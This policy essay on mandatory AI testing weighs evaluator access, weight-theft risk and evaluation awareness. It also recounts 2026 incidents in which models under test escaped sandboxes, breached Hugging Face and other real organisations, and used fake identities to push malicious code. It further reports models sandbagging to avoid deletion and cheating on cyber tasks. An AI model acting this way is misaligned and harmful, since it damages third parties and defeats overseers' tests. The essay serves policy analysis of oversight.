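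Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By that logic, the exploit in Amazon's report would probably also score 0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A regulator shouldn't simply adopt a scale from a company with a direct interest in the scores, but it would need some scale to avoid both overreacting and doing nothing.

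There is less evidence that testing delays releases. OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but that doesn't show that a test had found anything. A worrying result also doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market on 28 September 2026, when AISI published its findings on the model's simulated supply-chain attacks.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The 2025 fixes count against the strongest version of this claim, because the companies made them even though neither institute could have blocked a release. But those fixes were a small enough burden that the companies wanted to make them. They don't show how a developer would respond to a finding that meant giving up a launch, which is the case where a legal power would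 matter most.

Secrecy makes it hard to learn how often American tests change anything. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the president's executive order. The government has not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A law could make testing compulsory and still keep all of this secret, so supporters who want evidence that tests work should also ask for published results.

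### Whether voluntary access is enough

Short testing windows are probably the best evidence that voluntary access is inadequate. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. It estimated that tests needing more manual work take another one to two weeks. It said the deepest tests, which include attacks by experts and sometimes studies of whether the model helps people perform harmful tasks, can take several weeks.

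By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test a model. That is only enough time for automated tests, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from those. Testers also often share a single capped connection to the model, so they run out of queries before they can finish a large evaluation.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit model tester METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. Hatheway notes that METR also receives computing credits from developers whose models it tests. These are good reasons to worry that a tester might soften a criticism or avoid a difficult request, but neither Chan nor Hatheway gives an example of a tester doing so.

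In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien agrees that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests, and proposes that Congress consider requiring secure access for outside evaluators and funding their work. The funding matters because tests would still be expensive even with guaranteed access. One evaluation company told Axios that for a harder cybersecurity test, it would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

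Opponents of a mandate can answer that major developers already submit their models. Five companies have agreements with CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as all the major frontier developers in the United States, although that leaves out Meta.

Some of this cooperation also goes beyond what a law could easily compel. During AISI's work on biological safeguards, OpenAI's staff met the testers about once a week and built special configurations for them. Anthropic had daily contact with government testers during critical phases. A developer that faces fines might instead provide only what the law requires and send lawyers to the meetings. A law could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving room for voluntary work beyond it, but it can't guarantee the same goodwill.

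A better reply from supporters of a mandate is that access can disappear quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, though AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access either. Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a report in the Telegraph.

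An American testing law would not necessarily have helped, because the September request came from the American government and concerned a foreign tester. A British law might have forced the companies to disobey one government or the other. The episode suggests that voluntary access is fragile, but it is weaker evidence that any particular mandate would secure it. A statute may also need to protect the tester as well as bind the developer. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that one of its directors lost the job after four days.

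Voluntary access works in some cases, so a mandate would add the most where a developer refuses to take part, where testers need more time than a launch schedule allows, or where an existing arrangement might end.

### What a failed attempt leaves unknown

A test can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A regulator that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

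Testers who are worried only about human misuse need to be better than the misusers at drawing out a model's abilities, but they don't need to find everything it could ever do. Fine-tuning and access to versions with reduced safeguards can give them that advantage over an amateur, but perhaps not over a well-funded state. The advantage also disappears if the weights leak, since an attacker can then do everything the tester did.

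Tests can also overstate abilities. AISI gave several models cybersecurity tasks with fixed rules and counted how often they went outside the task's limits or took a banned shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%, according to The Decoder. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. If a tester doesn't notice the shortcut, a model may appear to have solved a problem that was beyond it.

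### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Such a model could deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with real users. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

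O'Brien also cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Its output revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on the output to detect this awareness would therefore miss most cases.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would try to sabotage safety research, a setting where bad behaviour would be especially serious. It also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, and how inclined they were to do so. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. AISI calls the results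 encouraging but cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might miss.

A newer benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), directly measures how reliably each model can tell tests from real use. It uses transcripts of the tests that developers currently report for frontier models and transcripts from a range of real uses. It also measures how easily models can detect each test, which could help evaluators replace the most obvious ones. To make the comparisons fairer, the researchers calibrate the measurement for each model and adjust for differences in which models generated the transcripts.

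A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so a high recognition rate doesn't mean that the test's results are worthless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from 2026 on this point. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

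But the results can become too uncertain to use. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. They had trained that model to act differently when tested, so the method may not work as well on a model that learned to do so by itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

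### How much a pass is worth

Suppose developers build 100 models and 5 of them are dangerous. A test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. On average, it catches 3 dangerous models, misses 2 and wrongly flags 9.5 harmless ones. Of the 87.5 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or 2.3%, compared with 5% before testing.

Now suppose that evaluation awareness cuts the detection rate to 20%. The test catches 1 dangerous model and misses 4, so 4 of the 89.5 models that pass, or 4.5%, are dangerous. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true rates.

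| | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 60% detection | 3 | 2 | 9.5 | 2.3% |
| 20% detection | 1 | 4 | 9.5 | 4.5% |

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of passing models that are dangerous is p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)). When d equals f, dangerous and harmless models pass equally often, so a pass provides no information about whether a model is dangerous. A test with a 20% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate is uncomfortably close to that case.

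Even the weaker test reduces the number of dangerous models if developers fix or withhold every one it catches. It could still increase total harm through false assurance, if people drop other precautions because a model passed. Suppose each missed model does k times as much harm as it would have done untested. With 60% detection, the two missed models do more harm than the original five only if k is above 2.5. With 20% detection, four models get through, so k needs to exceed only 1.25. Developers and regulators should therefore keep other safeguards, such as monitoring after release, especially when a model may have recognised its tests.

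A passing result may also apply to one form of release but not another. Bowen and colleagues describe a model that has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses to use them. Such a model may be safe enough to offer through a company's own interface but not to release with open weights, since users could then remove the refusals.

Requiring a second test would help if the two tests made independent mistakes. If each caught 60% of dangerous models, together they would catch 84%, though they would also flag 19% of the harmless ones. But a model that recognises the first test may well recognise the second, in which case the second would add much less.

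These figures apply to both voluntary and compulsory testing. To isolate the effect of a mandate, suppose developers already submit 80 of the 100 models voluntarily. If dangerous models are equally common among the remaining 20, one of the five is there, and compulsory tests with 60% detection would catch 0.6 more on average. If developers with something to hide are more likely to refuse, and three of the five are among those 20, the tests would catch 1.8 more on average.

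## What evaluators need to see, and what that access exposes

A test's ability to catch dangerous models depends partly on how much access the testers have. Testers who can only send prompts have to guess which ones will bring out a hidden ability, while testers who can retrain the model can look for it more directly. But deeper access also gives the testers, and anyone who breaks into their systems, more to steal or misuse. A law that requires testing therefore has to specify how much access testers get. The EU's Code of Practice leaves this open, specifying only "appropriate" access.

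### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make "appropriate" more concrete. A developer can give testers access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it. The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3.

AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information. Testers can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. They also get versions with reduced safeguards, snapshots from different points in training, the model's unedited written reasoning and the ability to switch off its classifiers. With this access, testers can find obvious vulnerabilities and usually tell whether a model failed at a task or refused it. However, anyone who takes over a tester's account can also use the unfiltered model, even without having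 the weights.

AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data, see how its classifiers scored a prompt, and see the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Without these probabilities, testers must ask the same question more times to estimate how often the model would say something dangerous. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

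AL3 gives testers white-box access, which lets them see and change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They also get its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and they can retrain the model towards any goal they choose. White-box access could help with models that recognise tests, because testers may see from the activations that a model is holding back an ability.

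The levels also differ in what the developer tells the testers. At the minimal end, OpenAI attested to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is reassuring, but it did not show METR how well OpenAI had tested the model. Under AL3 the developer would share full internal reports and transcripts, so testers could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. The transcripts might also contain hazardous details, for example about specific pathogens.

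Time limits how much testers can do with any of this. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers can hardly build new white-box methods in a week. During a longer test, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one tested.

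More information can't fully replace deeper access. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, and testers would struggle to find one through prompts even if they had the entire training dataset.

The paper matches its levels to three standards in the Code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. It acknowledges that the Code can be read in other ways. The paper describes AL2 as clearly within developers' reach today. As of January 2026, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so the benefits of AL3 are still partly a prediction.

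### Why prompts alone can miss a danger

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They start from the fact that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, so the results depend on how well testers choose which ones to try.

They add that black-box testers can't study the model and its filters separately, although AL1's option to switch classifiers off largely answers this objection. It is harder to stop a developer that knows the test questions from training the model to answer those well while leaving the underlying fault in place.

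Gradients make the search for failures more efficient. Suppose a tester wants a string of characters that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Instead of trying many prompts and watching what happens, a tester with gradients can calculate which changes to the string are likely to bring the model closer to complying. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

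According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing strings on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also weakens the case for demanding white-box access to every model, since testers can get some of the benefit from an open substitute.

White-box methods can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. To show that a model doesn't pander to its users' politics, an auditor limited to prompts can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be tailoring its answers to them. According to the paper, however, such methods are imperfect, and researchers don't yet know how to analyse large models thoroughly.

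Fine-tuning is perhaps the most practical reason to give evaluators more than prompt access. Several studies found that fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. Testers who can fine-tune a model therefore see roughly what someone who stole its weights would get.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box tests. They are easy to repeat, don't depend on how a model works inside, show how it would behave in practice, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper calls black-box access the necessary minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Casper's argument is compatible with this, since necessary access may not be sufficient. The disagreement is about how many more dangers deeper access would reveal, and whether finding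 them is worth the added exposure.

Later research has strengthened Casper's argument somewhat. A 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues cites several 2025 studies in which researchers altered models' internals and found harmful behaviour that prompts had missed. Those studies used open models, so they support the principle but don't show how much testers would find in a closed frontier model. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and some of his 2024 co-authors worked for the evaluator Apollo Research, so these opinions are not independent.

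The government tests of 2025 suggest that how much access evaluators need depends on the danger they are testing for. AISI and CAISI found universal jailbreaks without the model weights, using prompts, several versions of the safeguards and inside information such as classifier scores. That is about AL2 access, and it seems to be enough for testing safeguards. The case for AL3 is stronger when a model might be hiding an ability, because testers then can't trust its answers.

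### What each kind of access exposes

In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues examined the risks of giving evaluators access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts. The 39 participants included engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. The report presents a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of seven threats, with an eighth column for the harm that may follow.

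Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training another model on the first one's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Manipulation means changing the model itself, and jailbreaking means getting round its safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. Other threats are stolen credentials and access persistence, in which an intruder uses a tester's access that was left open after the test. The eighth column, weaponisation, covers using the model's abilities to do real harm.

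| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals ("write") | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
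| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

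"High" means that the attack would be much harder without this kind of access, "medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it helps indirectly. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do, so adding up a row doesn't give an overall risk.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification. Their overall ranking also doesn't follow mechanically from the table. They name queries and test results as the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, yet they give configuration fewer ratings and no "high". The matrix is best read as a checklist from informed people, some of whom work for companies with an interest in how much access outsiders get. One such company, Google, supported the project, although the report includes a disclaimer that its views don't necessarily represent Google's.

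The project's scope matters more for a debate about mandates, because it covered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators or law enforcement. A European Commission inspector who could read a model's weights could copy them, as a private tester could, but the matrix contains no evidence on what a government might do with its access. Some of the threats are also hypothetical.

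#### Changing the model

Hurel and colleagues rank write access as the most dangerous kind. Changing a model's weights affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a jailbreak lasts only for the session. An attacker with write access could remove the model's refusals or plant a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

This reasoning assumes that the altered copy reaches other users. If testers fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, an intruder could misuse that copy but could not sabotage the one customers use. The matrix puts both cases in one row, which probably explains why two groups of researchers seem to disagree. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues give write access their worst ratings. A rule on access should treat the two cases separately, since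 testers often need to fine-tune a model but rarely need to change the copy customers use.

#### Reading the weights

Reading a file on a computer is nearly the same operation as copying it. Testers who can read all of a model's weights on their own machines therefore have a copy, and if someone steals that copy, the developer can't revoke it.

Thieves can also steal from a model through queries, but they get less. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil its models. Distillation requires many queries, which the developer may notice, and the copy may not match the original. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini stole part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. They used the kind of probabilities that AL2 would give testers, which can reveal details such as a model's size and architecture.

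A ban on sharing weights would not be a reliable safeguard, because some other internal values, such as the weights multiplied by the activations they act on, might let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also point out that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much. They suggest letting developers object to specific requests and having someone rule on the dispute.

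#### Keeping the results

A tester's report can be dangerous even after the tester's access to the model ends. If it lists 12 jailbreaks that worked, the prompts that failed and the scores that trigger the classifiers, someone who steals it can skip weeks of searching for jailbreaks. AISI's vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would have helped an attacker in this way before OpenAI fixed the flaws.

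Such a report loses much of its value once the developer has fixed the flaws it identifies. A threat model, which describes the attacks a developer expects, may stay useful for longer. The matrix rates training data high for capability reconstruction because stolen information about a developer's methods and data pipelines can help a competitor build a similar model.

Laws can expose models' weaknesses even if they don't require developers to give outsiders any access. A regulator that collected every developer's unredacted test results would hold a guide to the weaknesses of several frontier models. The regulator could reduce this danger by asking for conclusions and methods and leaving the working attacks with the developer, but it would then have to take more on trust.

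### Leaks through testers and contractors

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in early 2023 is the standard example of a model leaking through outsiders. According to the RUSI report, Meta distributed LLaMA to approved researchers without restricting access to the model or to the underlying data and software. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak.

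Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta had already sent copies of the weights outside the company, so no one had to hack in to get them. Once anyone could download the weights, Meta had no practical way to get them back. The leak is strong evidence against sending complete weights to many recipients under light controls, but weaker evidence against testing in general. It also happened without any legal mandate.

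Contractors have since exposed material that was less sensitive. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a company working for Anthropic had left a folder open to the public that included guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no sign that anyone had misused it. The company was helping to train models, not evaluating them for safety, so the case shows only that outside firms can mishandle developers' files.

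A case from April 2026 is much closer to the critics' worry. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos, a model Anthropic considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. They gained access the day Anthropic announced it would give the model to a limited number of companies for testing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

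At least one reported case from this period involved an evaluator in a broad sense. But "evaluates" can cover commercial work such as rating a model's answers, so the contractor may not have been an independent safety tester. Fortune (2026) describes the person only as a third-party contractor. The account comes from an anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread to its own systems.

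The harm seems to have been small. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice the group. If that is right, a more dangerous group could have hidden the same way, at least until it began its attacks.

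These users could send prompts to Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the account. Meta had no comparable way to cut off access after LLaMA's weights leaked.

A vendor's mistake also contributed to a 2026 failure in which models got out, rather than intruders getting in as in the Mythos case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the misconfiguration behind its models' break-ins at three organisations was in a third party's evaluation environment.

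Neither the LLaMA breach nor the Mythos breach came through a government tester. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how well government laboratories would protect model weights if a law required them to hold copies. These laboratories have tested only some models, apparently without receiving the weights, and they might keep a breach secret.

### How extra copies change the risk

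Suppose each site that holds a model's weights has a 1% chance each year of having them stolen. If five testers keep copies in addition to the developer, the yearly risk of at least one theft rises from 1% to about 5.9%, assuming the risks at the six sites are independent. This is because the chance that all six stay secure is 0.99^6, or about 94.1%. With n sites and a yearly chance p at each, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

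The risk builds up over time because nobody can undo a theft. The chance of a theft over three years is about 3% with one site and 16.5% with six. A three-year-old model may no longer be at the frontier, though, so a theft late in that period would probably matter less.

The 1% is invented, and real sites would differ. If the developer is already an easy target, with a 20% yearly chance of theft, five testers at 1% each raise the total to 23.9%, a much smaller relative increase than the sixfold one in the first example. But if the developer's chance is 1% and the testers are careless, at 5% each, the total rises to 23.4%. A mandate that sends weights to poorly protected testers could therefore increase the risk of theft far more than one that sends them to a few well-protected ones.

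| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets the weights |
|---|---|
| Developer only, at 1% | 1% |
| Developer and five testers, each at 1%, independent | 5.9% |
| Developer at 20%, five testers at 1% each | 23.9% |
| Developer at 1%, five testers at 5% each | 23.4% |
| Five visiting teams at the developer's site, each adding 0.1 points | 1.5% |
| Six sites at about 1% each, with half the risk shared | 3.4% |
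| Six sites at 1% each, with all the risk shared | 1% |

#### Testing without new copies

If testers work at the developer's site, no new copy is made and there is still only one site. Visitors still add some risk because they could steal something or bring in an infected device. If each of five teams adds a tenth of a percentage point, the total risk is 1.5%, far below 5.9%.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can give auditors deep access in this way, or through a suitable interface, while keeping the weights on their servers. They think this can bring the risk of leaks close to that of existing practices. They also suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because developers regularly hire each other's employees. These arguments are plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often auditors or employees leak information.

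Testing through queries doesn't require giving evaluators a copy of the weights, but it creates accounts that thieves can steal. Suppose five testers each have a 2% yearly chance of having their account stolen. The chance that at least one account is stolen in a year is 9.6%, higher than the chance of theft with six copies of the weights. But a stolen account usually causes less harm than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. If a stolen copy of the weights caused 100 units of harm and a stolen account caused 5, the five extra copies would add about 4.9 units of expected harm a year, while the accounts would add about 0.5.

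The comparison could reverse if a single session with an unfiltered model were enough to plan a catastrophe. Query access is therefore safest when the developer notices misuse quickly, which the Mythos case suggests doesn't always happen.

The form of access therefore matters more than whether it is compulsory. Mandatory testing through queries or at the developer's site would add few or no copies of the weights, while requiring six agencies to each keep the weights would be much closer to the 5.9% example. The EU's July regulation lets the Commission request access to weights but does not specify whether it may copy them, so either outcome is possible.

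#### When sites fail together

The 5.9% figure is also correct only if the risk of a break-in at one site is unrelated to the risk at the others. In practice, testers may use the same cloud provider or software. If the whole 1% risk came from one flaw that all six sites share, thieves could get into either every site or none, so the chance of losing the weights would be 1%, the same as with a single site. If half of each site's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 3.4%.

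If each site's own risk stays the same, at least one theft is less likely when sites tend to fail together than when they fail independently. Several copies might then leak at once, but that makes little difference because a thief needs only one.

But links between companies can also raise each site's risk. According to Tom's Hardware, the group that reached Mythos guessed where to find it from Anthropic's naming patterns, which it had learned from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The intruders at Mercor had got in through a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source tool. Mercor's data thus helped the group reach the model through another company. Counting only the sites that hold a model would miss this route. If such leaks doubled each site's yearly risk to 2%, six otherwise independent sites would have a combined risk of 11.4%.

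A law that made every tester use the same approved software could raise or lower the risk. Good software would make each site harder to break into, but attackers would have more reason to look for a flaw in it, because one flaw would open every site.

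## When the tests themselves cause harm

Protecting a tester's systems from intruders does nothing to stop the model being tested from reaching outside systems. In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations from the systems of a developer, a private testing firm and a government institute.

### Why a capability test is hazardous

In a test of hacking ability, evaluators reduce a highly capable model's safeguards, give it working tools and instruct it to break into something. If the test environment fails to contain the model, it can reach real systems while it is already trying to attack something.

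The way testers run these exercises adds to the danger. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a rare accident becomes likely. If each run has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one is about 39% in 10,000 runs and over 99% in 100,000.

Impossible tasks seem especially risky. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on an improvised message board during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The longer the agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to use the board.

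### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym itself, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. The company switched off its cyber classifiers and left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

On 8 July, agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. By 13 July they had run code on 41 parts of its live dataset service, taken credentials, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

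Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July, after an alert about odd activity inside its network.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the supporting service, and they shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with new restrictions, and agents reached the internet the next day.

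In later experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. These results are preliminary and self-reported, but they suggest that testers could keep some restraints in place during tests. Unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, an instruction to stay inside the test network might not interfere with measuring hacking ability.

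### Misconfigured tests at Irregular

The accidents in Anthropic's evaluations happened in an environment built by the Israeli testing firm Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the models did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither company knew about.

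In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

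Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found these three the next day among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

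The search had also missed a fourth incident, which went unnoticed from January until August, when Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Other developers had accidents with the same firm. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website and operated it using credentials the model found. According to OpenAI (2026), the causes were again an environment mistakenly connected to the internet and a fictional target whose name matched a real one. The model ran with reduced safeguards, and Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also names Irregular as the testing firm in an incident involving Meta. Because several of these cases involve the same firm,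 they are weaker evidence about testing firms in general than the same number of cases from different firms would be.

Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they thought the internet was a simulation. But when its researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and its reasoning biased, although it also believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents.

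A model's written statements about its situation are therefore a poor basis for safety. One type of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

### AISI's open internet connection

AISI ran its July exercise with the developers' classifiers off and deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which invented several identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35.

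The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation live. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the danger was obvious, particularly after the Hugging Face incident. The dates support them, since the exercise started four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI also had a warning from its own work, an experiment it had described in April in which an agent inside a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.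 But AISI found its accident in three days, while Anthropic's went unnoticed for months.

Testing several companies' models together created another problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. A developer testing only its own models would not face this risk, but an outside tester often would.

### Whether a mandate would cause more accidents

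None of these accidents depended on a law that forces developers to admit outsiders. The EU requires evaluations of some models on its market, but most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a research prototype, which a duty to test models before release might never have covered.

The number of accidents a mandate would add depends partly on how often tests go wrong. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more plausible, but nobody has a reliable accident rate. Anthropic's first count was 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI, whose runs all had open internet access, found trouble in about 1 in 12.

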